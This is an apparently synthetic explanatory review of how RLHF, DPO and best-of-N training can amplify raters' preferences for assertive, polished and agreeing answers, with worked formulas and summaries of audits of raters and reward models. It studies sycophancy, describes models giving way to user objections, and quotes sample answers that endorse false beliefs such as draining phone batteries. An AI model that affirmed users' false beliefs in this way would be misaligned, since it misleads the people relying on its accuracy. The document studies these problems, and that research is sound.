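# Effects of preference-based training on fluency, confidence and sycophancy in language model answers

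## How human ratings become model behaviour

Preference-based training is a stage in making chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a rater (either a paid annotator or an ordinary user) judges which is best, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. Raters see whole answers and often cannot check every claim, so researchers suspect that the method favours answers that sound good over answers that are right.

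Suppose a user writes: "A phone battery lasts longer if it runs down to zero before every charge, so what's the fastest way to drain mine?" The belief is false for the lithium-ion batteries in modern phones, which wear out sooner with full discharges. It survives from the days of nickel-cadmium batteries. An assistant could reply in at least four ways:

- confident agreement: "Turn the screen to full brightness and stream video. Draining it completely each time keeps the battery healthy."
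- confident correction: "Don't drain it. Full discharges shorten the life of a phone battery, so top it up whenever it suits you."
- hedged correction: "I'm not certain, but I think that advice was for older batteries, and running a newer phone to zero may do some harm."
- clarifying question: "Which phone is it, and is the battery giving you trouble already, for example by dying early?"

A hurried rater who knows about batteries will probably pick the confident correction. A rater who doesn't sees two fluent, confident answers that contradict each other, and only the one that agrees with the user does what the user asked. The hedged correction is right but sounds less expert, and the response that asks a question has not yet given the user anything.

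Raters work under time pressure. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports that when Google's chatbot was Bard, raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two answers, and some said they were guessing. A later rater for a Google contractor told The Guardian that her time per task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each (casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the article). Google replied that the ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models, so the Guardian article is better evidence about working conditions than about how Gemini was made.

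Careful comparison is slow and fallible. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed about seven minutes (419 seconds) just to rank a pair of long answers to deliberately difficult questions. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three factual errors in one of two long answers. Excluding ties, three raters preferred the answer without the planted errors about 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

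### From text prediction to a reward

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The usual amount is 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). The resulting model continues the text it is given. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", one such model supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to list other politicians' offices.

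Fine-tuning on example answers turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. Preference-based training starts from the resulting model, which may already have habits of tone from the pretraining text or from the people who wrote the examples.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers give 36 pairs. Many projects instead ask raters to choose between two answers and grade the preference from "much better" to "slightly better". Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen answer may be wrong, since the rater only has to prefer it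 to the other one. The pair also does not record why the rater preferred it. In an illustration from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, the answer "Paris" is rejected in favour of one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, although both name the right capital.

Raters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and had only one person judge most pairs because of the cost. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. That study concerned how an assistant should use its memory of a user, where taste matters more than fact, so raters may be more consistent on factual questions.

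The reward model has to turn these noisy verdicts into a score. It is usually a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To link scores to choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Training nudges the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters really made. Read backwards, the formula gives the difference in reward that a given win rate implies, which is the logarithm of the odds. If answer A wins 62% of the time, then

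r_A − r_B = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

or about 0.5. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% win rate and a difference of 2 to 88%. Only differences count: adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to a trait, whose reward gap is the average reward of answers that have it minus the average reward of answers that lack it. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in how sure they sound, and prefer the surer version 62% of the time in every pair. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly has a reward gap of about 0.5 in favour of sounding sure, whether the answers are right or wrong.

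Scoring each answer with a single number loses information about raters' preferences. If raters prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, no three scores can express all three preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tries to fix this weakness.

### Optimising against the reward

In the last step of RLHF the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drive the model towards whatever odd text happens to score best. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

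maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, averaged over the new model's own answers. An answer that is ten times as likely as before contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty on that answer is 0.23, less than half of a 0.5 advantage in reward. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. (Some theoretical papers write the penalty with 1/β, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The penalty also keeps the model among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), but it does not measure whether an answer is true.

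Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. The ideal solution to the objective above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward in terms of the two models: r equals β times the logarithm of new probability over starting probability, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete. Substituting this into Bradley-Terry gives a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers:

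loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. DPO does not use a separate reward model, but if raters preferred confident answers, the model can still learn that preference from the pairs.

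Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. Raising N from 4 to 64 gives the reward model's preferences, sound or not, more influence over what the user sees. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

Commercial training is now much more complex than this outline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, describes several weighted reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically, without a rater. AI judges also do much of the comparing, and Lambert says that the balance of human and AI judgements behind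 the latest models is unknown. Human raters remain part of the process, and Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI employs people to rate answers. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes professionals whom data companies pay to write detailed criteria for good work. According to the article, chatbots built on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real use. This is a journalist's summary of industry opinion and is not based on measurements.

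### Polish, confidence and sycophancy

Grammar no longer does much to distinguish good machine text from bad. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), people marked errors in 900 outputs, mostly from 2023 models, and found fluency errors in fewer than 1%. Raters who want a quick way to choose must therefore rely on other surface qualities. From here on, "polish" means smooth wording, length, lists and technical vocabulary, regardless of whether the answer is right.

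Assertiveness is how sure an answer sounds, regardless of its accuracy. Hedges ("I'm not sure, but") lower it and strengtheners ("I'm certain that") raise it. Hosking and colleagues raised or lowered it with a hidden instruction to write authoritatively or cautiously. Assertiveness was not entirely independent of polish, though, because readers also tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive.

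Stated confidence is narrower. It is a probability or score that the model gives for its own answer, such as "I'm 70% sure", and it can be right or wrong in a way that tone cannot. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it attaches 70%. The usual summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, group the answers by stated confidence, take the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Ten answers are enough to show the working:

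| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. A real test needs far more than ten answers, since one lucky guess changes these figures a lot in so small a sample. A model can also have zero error without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Six of the ten answers here are right, so a model that attached 60% confidence to every answer would achieve this.

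Sycophancy is affirming what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure it as the rate at which a model endorses a false belief signalled in the prompt, excluding mistakes it would make anyway. They note that other researchers use the term more broadly to include excessive praise, emotional validation and silent acceptance of the user's framing.

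These traits do not always occur together. The confident correction in the battery example is assertive and correct without being sycophantic. An answer can also be both hedged and sycophantic. When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its response began by stating that there was no clear answer, offered several theories about altered states and physical exertion, noted that hard evidence was lacking, and left the importance of eating socks up to the individual. The response hedges in nearly every sentence but never challenges the absurd premise. Training only for hedging could produce more answers like this.

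### The four links

The case against preference-based training depends on a causal chain in which raters favour a trait, the reward model learns it, training amplifies it, and users respond to it. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

Raters' preference for assertive answers does not by itself show that they are rewarding tone rather than accuracy. Writers who know a subject tend to sound sure, so assertiveness may be a fair clue to accuracy. A better test compares answers that are equally correct but differ in tone. A reward model may fail to learn a weak preference, or may instead reward a correlated feature, such as length. Researchers can test this by editing one feature of an answer and measuring how the score changes.

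Showing that preference training amplified a habit requires comparing the trained model with the starting model on the same prompts, because the habit may predate the ratings. Outsiders rarely have access to the starting model for commercial assistants, and Lambert describes the path from rating instructions through data to behaviour as largely unaudited. Users may recognise the flaws in a fluent answer, trust it, or trust it only on subjects they know little about. If the company trains on their thumbs-up clicks, these reactions also affect how the model later behaves.

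Human ratings can also reinforce traits other than confidence, such as hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, then discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions to raters to reward humility, but they did not test this.

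## Theory of how optimisation amplifies rater bias

A reward model that slightly favours agreement might change the trained model barely or substantially. Shapira and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, predict the size of this change from the starting model's answers and the rewards those answers earn. They assume that training finds the exact best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

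### Reweighting the starting model's answers

The ideal solution is the one from which DPO is derived, with e^(βr) as the weight on each answer:

new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average weight over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the optimisation pressure, the inverse of the penalty multiplier in the previous section, so β = 2 means a multiplier of 0.5.

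Now let g be any bounded measure of an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The first theorem gives the change in its average:

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance runs over the starting model's answers. A trait grows exactly when answers that have more of it tend to carry more weight. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

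change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the starting model's answers with the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it.

Suppose a starting model agrees with the false belief about draining phone batteries 40% of the time. Suppose also that β = 2 and that every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, as it would if raters preferred agreement 62% of the time. The weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for agreement and 1 for correction, so Z = 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1 ≈ 1.69. Agreement then rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 / 1.69 ≈ 0.24, from 40% to about 64%.

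Developers often apply much more pressure than this. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the penalty multiplier usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes β between 10 and 100. At β = 10, the same gap would raise agreement from 40% to 99%. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so this figure does not predict how any actual model will behave, but it does show that a small bias can produce a large increase in agreement under the formula.

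The same multiplication helps when raters are right. If correct answers win 62% of comparisons, ideal training makes them nearly universal, and Slocum and colleagues note that overweighting the majority can usefully filter out raters' random errors. A moderate β does not ensure that the trained model matches its raters. At β = 1, a 62% preference for agreement takes a model that starts out agreeing 40% of the time to 52%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that, even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the trained model matches the raters' split at that setting only if the starting model was evenly divided.

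Under weak pressure the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies:

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

At β = 0.1, agreement in the battery example rises only from 40% to 41.2%. When pressure is this weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which type of answer has the higher average reward. Strong pressure is less predictable, because the exponential favours the very highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and the other 1%, which are brilliant, earn 3. Agreeing answers have a much higher average reward, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 40% to 60%. At β = 3, however, it falls to 14%, because the rare brilliant corrections receive most of the weight. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards could have the opposite effect.

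The factor p(1 − p) explains why a model that is confident in the correct answer hardly shifts. The factor is 0.24 for a model that agrees 40% of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. With the same gap of 0.5 and β = 2, the second model goes from 1% to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. That is too strong for heavy optimisation, because at β = 10 the 1% becomes 60%, and only a model that almost never agrees at the start (one time in a million, say) would still rarely agree after training. The model must also remain confident after the user has stated the false belief. A model that answers a neutral question about batteries correctly may still become less confident when the user asserts the opposite.

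### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Only some of the ratings bear on the reward gap. A comparison between two agreeing answers helps to rank them against each other, and so does a comparison between two corrections. To learn how agreement compares with correction, a reward model needs mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. Shapira and colleagues therefore take P, the probability that the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair, convert it to log-odds and average over such pairs:

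B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, equals the reward gap if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly and the data are unlimited. Under these conditions, a positive B on a prompt means that weak optimisation increases agreement on that prompt.

A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive B. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it is so badly written that almost nobody chooses it. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But a 60% win rate contributes log-odds of only +0.41, while 1% contributes −4.60, so

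B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

The reward gap is slightly negative, so very weak optimisation makes agreement rarer. If all the corrections earn the same reward, however, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. At β = 2 it rises from 40% to 57%, because training can discard the terrible agreeing answers and keep the ones that raters mildly preferred. A majority preference for agreement therefore does not satisfy the condition of the weak-pressure theorem, but it can still make agreement more common at the settings that developers use.

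Raters' choices rarely fit Bradley-Terry exactly. A further theorem allows for this by subtracting from B a margin that depends on how far the reward model's predicted win rates are from the true ones. If all the win rates lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points lowers the guaranteed reward gap by 0.22. An error of five points lowers it by 0.56, more than the whole gap in the battery example. The paper also constructs an example of four answers with inconsistent preferences, where B is about +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is about −0.07.

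These theorems assume that the reward model can score each answer independently. A real reward model has to generalise from features that answers share. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how a reward model of restricted form, such as a single linear layer on top of a language model's internal features, can fail to score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the first.

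B measures raters' preference for answers that agree with the user, so it can be positive for users on both sides of the same question. Balancing left-wing and right-wing prompts does not remove this preference, since raters may favour the answer that agrees in each case.

### People who rate replies to their own prompts

Raters could favour answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt for at least two reasons. Some may know the belief is false but still pick the more supportive answer, and others may hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on independent ratings.

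The battery question shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that one person in five believes in draining batteries, that believers choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and that everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Independent raters then prefer agreement in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of −0.41. But the people who write prompts based on the false belief are believers, so if they rate the replies to their own prompts, they prefer agreement in 80% of comparisons and the gap is +1.39.

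Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the existing evidence is indirect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to compare preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, the preferred answer on false claims about morals or relationships was more validating than the rejected one 23 percentage points more often than it was less validating. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of the user, and −2 in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics.

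A better test would compare how the same people rate answers to their own prompts and to prompts they were given. The Community Alignment data might allow this, because its annotators first rated answers to set prompts, then wrote their own prompts and rated the replies (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Since their own prompts always came second, a researcher would have to separate the effect of authorship from that of practice or fatigue. The researcher would also need enough prompts that contain a false belief.

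### Tests on reward models

To measure reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues took questions from general-knowledge benchmarks and rewrote them as prompts from a mistaken user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

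Agreeing answers received higher rewards on average than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so these reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it varied little between reward models. This percentage does not reflect the size of the reward gaps, so it does not show whether optimisation over the whole set would raise or lower agreement. A few of the questions are also poorly suited to the purpose. For example, one of the three whose scores the paper plots asks for the model's favourite colour, and the user's guess of blue is not really a misconception.

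The staged answers are a bigger problem, because an instruction to confirm the user's view and justify it probably makes an answer more encouraging and assertive as well as less accurate. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, and they acknowledge that part of the measured gap may reflect this difference in style.

Their second experiment used best-of-N selection, which the theory can describe without assuming ideal training. An answer whose reward beats a fraction U of the starting model's answers gets a weight of N × U^(N−1). With N = 4, the median answer has a weight of 0.5 and an answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 2.9. With N = 64, the weight at the 90th percentile is only 0.08, and nearly all the weight falls on the top few per cent of answers.

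The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. The gap in the staged answers therefore also appeared in answers that another model wrote without such instructions. However, the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so the experiment is only weak evidence that biased human ratings caused the gaps, though it is good evidence about selection. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. Commercial reward models are often much larger than the public ones, and their gaps may differ.

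Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification during training, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to satisfy grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. The instructions emphasising "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 10 training steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained to suppress it. The difference was 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 points after 1,000, when the average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%.

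The theory predicts this steady growth, but the growth is far smaller than the jump from 40% to 99% that ideal training would give in the battery example. The team had also picked 20 values likely to favour sycophancy. Of another 20 chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

### Hedging and polish

The reweighting formula also applies to features other than agreement. The measure g could record whether an answer hedges, or count its bullet points up to some maximum. Suppose a starting model hedges in 40% of its answers, and raters prefer the unhedged version 62% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. At β = 2, hedging falls to 20%. The mixed-pair result also holds for pairs of one hedged and one unhedged answer.

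Outside such simple examples, the formula depends on the reward for the whole answer. If hedged answers are wrong more often, training on ratings from people who care only about accuracy will still make hedging rarer. Lists could become more common because well-informed answers contain them more often. An increase in polish after training therefore does not prove that raters wanted polish.

The conjecture about self-rated prompts does not carry over as easily, because it depends on the rater sharing a belief with the user. The theory also covers calibration only partly. A researcher can label a single answer "confident and wrong" and track that label, but calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Slocum and colleagues make a related argument that training which concentrates probability on the preferred option will leave the model overconfident, whether or not that option is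 right. Their argument concerns how likely the model is to choose each answer, and does not show that the answers will sound surer or state higher confidence.

### Whether comparisons can separate agreement from quality

If a reward gap causes sycophancy, developers can try to remove the gap with a penalty on agreement, which Shapira and colleagues derive. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that the flaw lies in positive preferences themselves. When raters choose the better answer, they weigh accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities, and how much each matters depends on the situation and on the others. A single verdict loses most of this information. Agreement is a simple feature that correlates with perceived quality, so the model learns it instead, and Cheng thinks no amount of preference data can prevent this. Cheng would ask raters what is wrong with an answer,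 because errors are separate, checkable and finite in number.

Cheng cites the amplification theorem in support, but the theorem is conditional. When raters prefer corrections strongly enough, B is negative and the same training makes agreement rarer. Comparisons can also separate agreement from accuracy, provided that users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Let a be the reward for agreeing and c the reward for being correct, and suppose that the two simply add up. When the user's belief is true, an agreeing answer beats a disagreeing one by a + c. When the belief is false, it beats the correction by a − c. If agreement wins 88% of the first kind of comparison and 27% of the second, then

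a + c = 2 and a − c = −1, so a = 0.5 and c = 1.5

These raters slightly favour agreement and strongly favour accuracy. Real preferences follow this pattern less neatly, and the reward model must identify which beliefs are false to separate agreement from accuracy, but the comparison format does not prevent it from doing so.

Cheng is right about the quantity of data. The theorem already assumes unlimited ratings, so collecting more from the same people on the same prompts will not turn a positive B negative. But asking raters what is wrong with an answer may not help either, because a rater who believes in draining batteries will say that the correction is false. Cheng's most striking example of successful negative feedback is in mathematics, where there is a definite answer to check against, and the checking may matter more than the negative form of the signal. Cheng also concedes that helpfulness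 and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions. The paper reports no new experiments.

Formal work supports narrower versions of the complaint. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that a developer cannot in general tell from anonymous two-way choices whether to average out a disagreement, cater to each side or ask for more information. Asking the same rater repeated questions and allowing raters to abstain can supply the missing information. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that for certain priorities, no number of local comparisons reveals how much weight a person gives them. Neither result is about agreement with users, and neither rules out improvement through better questions or models.

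Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious difficulty for both Shapira and colleagues and Cheng in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model first answered correctly. When the user then objected, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

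Yet the training pairs did not favour agreement, which an AI judge found in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% if it was true. The same two equations convert these percentages into a reward of about −0.1 for agreement and 2.0 for accuracy.

The likely explanation is the difference between the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen answer and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected one. The large model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and DPO seems to have made the student resemble the large model in this respect too, although only 11 conversations in the dataset showed a user correcting a fact. The mixed-pair theorem assumes that raters' preferences on each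 prompt are known, so it does not cover what a model infers about a kind of prompt with very few ratings.

The comparisons passed on a trait that nobody had asked for, but the direction of the effect depended on which answers were labelled as chosen, so this is not clear support for Cheng. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from these two models, the student gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, it gave way 0.6% of the time, far less than the starting model. The labels here came from AI models and a rule about size, so the experiment is not evidence about human taste. But it shows that pairwise training can remove sycophancy as well as add it, and that inspecting the pairs for flattery would not have revealed which to expect.

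## Audits of what human raters and reward models prefer

Ordinary ratings seldom show how much a single trait affects the reward, because an answer that sounds more confident than another usually also differs in facts and length. Researchers have therefore either analysed large collections of ratings and adjusted for the other differences, or rewritten answers to change one trait and recorded which version people or reward models prefer.

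### Errors that assertive wording hides

Hosking and colleagues first collected ordinary news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in them, and a separate group scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. When the researchers used the errors to predict the scores, refusals to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors and misreported source material had much smaller effects. Raters may not have minded these errors, or may not have noticed them.

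A second experiment suggests that they often failed to notice. Five models from 2023 answered the same kinds of prompt, sometimes with a hidden instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs, and the researchers labelled 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

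| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers judged the assertive outputs the most reliable of the three tones and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers ranked the tones in the opposite order. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious text at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive text at less than a tenth of it. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, so they had little reason to check for long.

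Each rate is based on only about 60 outputs, because the 300 outputs were spread over five instructions (the other two asked for simple or complex language), and the 12.5% represents about six errors. The researchers, who knew their own hypothesis, concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also noticed that cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive text than it does that assertive text contains more errors.

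Complex language did not make factual errors harder to notice in the same way. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of simply worded outputs and 4.4% of complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both, but a slightly smaller share in the complex outputs.

As an attention check, raters sometimes saw an output beside a prompt it had not been written for. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the truth of a statement does not depend on the prompt. A poor first impression apparently made them more suspicious of the rest of the output. An assertive tone may have the opposite effect and make raters less likely to suspect factual errors.

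Raters' scores for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. At least three things other than a taste for assertiveness could have contributed to this:

- The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals sound unsure and raters dislike them, and the paper mentions excluding them only from its analysis of errors.
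- The instruction changed what models wrote as well as how they wrote it. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, a cautious Command 52B professed to know little about the subject and described ordinary gin instead.
- The form that measured assertiveness called it "persuasiveness", which is closer to a judgement of quality.

Quality scores were also only slightly higher with the assertive instruction than with no instruction, and lowest for the cautious outputs. Most of the difference between the assertive and cautious outputs therefore came from a penalty for caution.

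Raters may do better when they can see a correct version, as in the experiment with planted errors. Hosking's crowdworkers also saw outputs in pairs, but the two outputs came from different models and either could be wrong.

### Agreement with the user in existing ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for agreement in the ratings that Anthropic had collected for HH-RLHF. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of the dataset that concerns helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became a number φ: +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if they were similar. The team then fitted a logistic regression:

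P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula, so each coefficient α estimates the reward gap for one feature with the others held equal. The regression predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of new pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No feature changed the win rate by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although sounding authoritative had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

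A win rate of 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If a starting model agreed with a false belief 40% of the time, ideal training with this gap would raise the rate to 52% at β = 2 and to 88% at β = 10. So a preference too weak to notice in any single rating could matter after heavy optimisation, if it applies when the user is wrong.

The regression is weakest on that last condition. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, but the analysis can separate the two only as well as GPT-4 could tell which answer was true. Where GPT-4 missed a difference in accuracy, the regression may have attributed a preference for the correct answer to agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues checked the labels by hand and thought that any errors were too few to matter in so large a sample, but a large sample does not remove systematic errors. The ranking also slightly overstates the effect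 of agreement, because that feature adds together two labels (for beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied) while the others have one each.

The team collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a convincing answer that agreed with the user and a correction that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. These crowdworkers had not written the prompts. If people who hold a belief are more likely to reward agreement with it, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, people who held these misconceptions would have chosen the correction less often.

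Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It scored sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", gave no reason, so the 95% may reflect a preference for explanation as much as for agreement.

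The test was deliberately severe. Each sycophantic answer was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were not selected this way. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. The results show that a persuasive false answer can beat a good correction, but not how often raters face such a choice in ordinary work.

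### Doubt, emphasis and plain statements

An answer can sound authoritative because it includes strengtheners or because it has no hedges, and a rater might like either. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted the two separately in four public datasets used to train a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant.

Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Within pairs, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with strengtheners. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with strengtheners.

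Raters therefore had a mild bias against expressed doubt, but no taste for loud certainty. They liked plain statements best.

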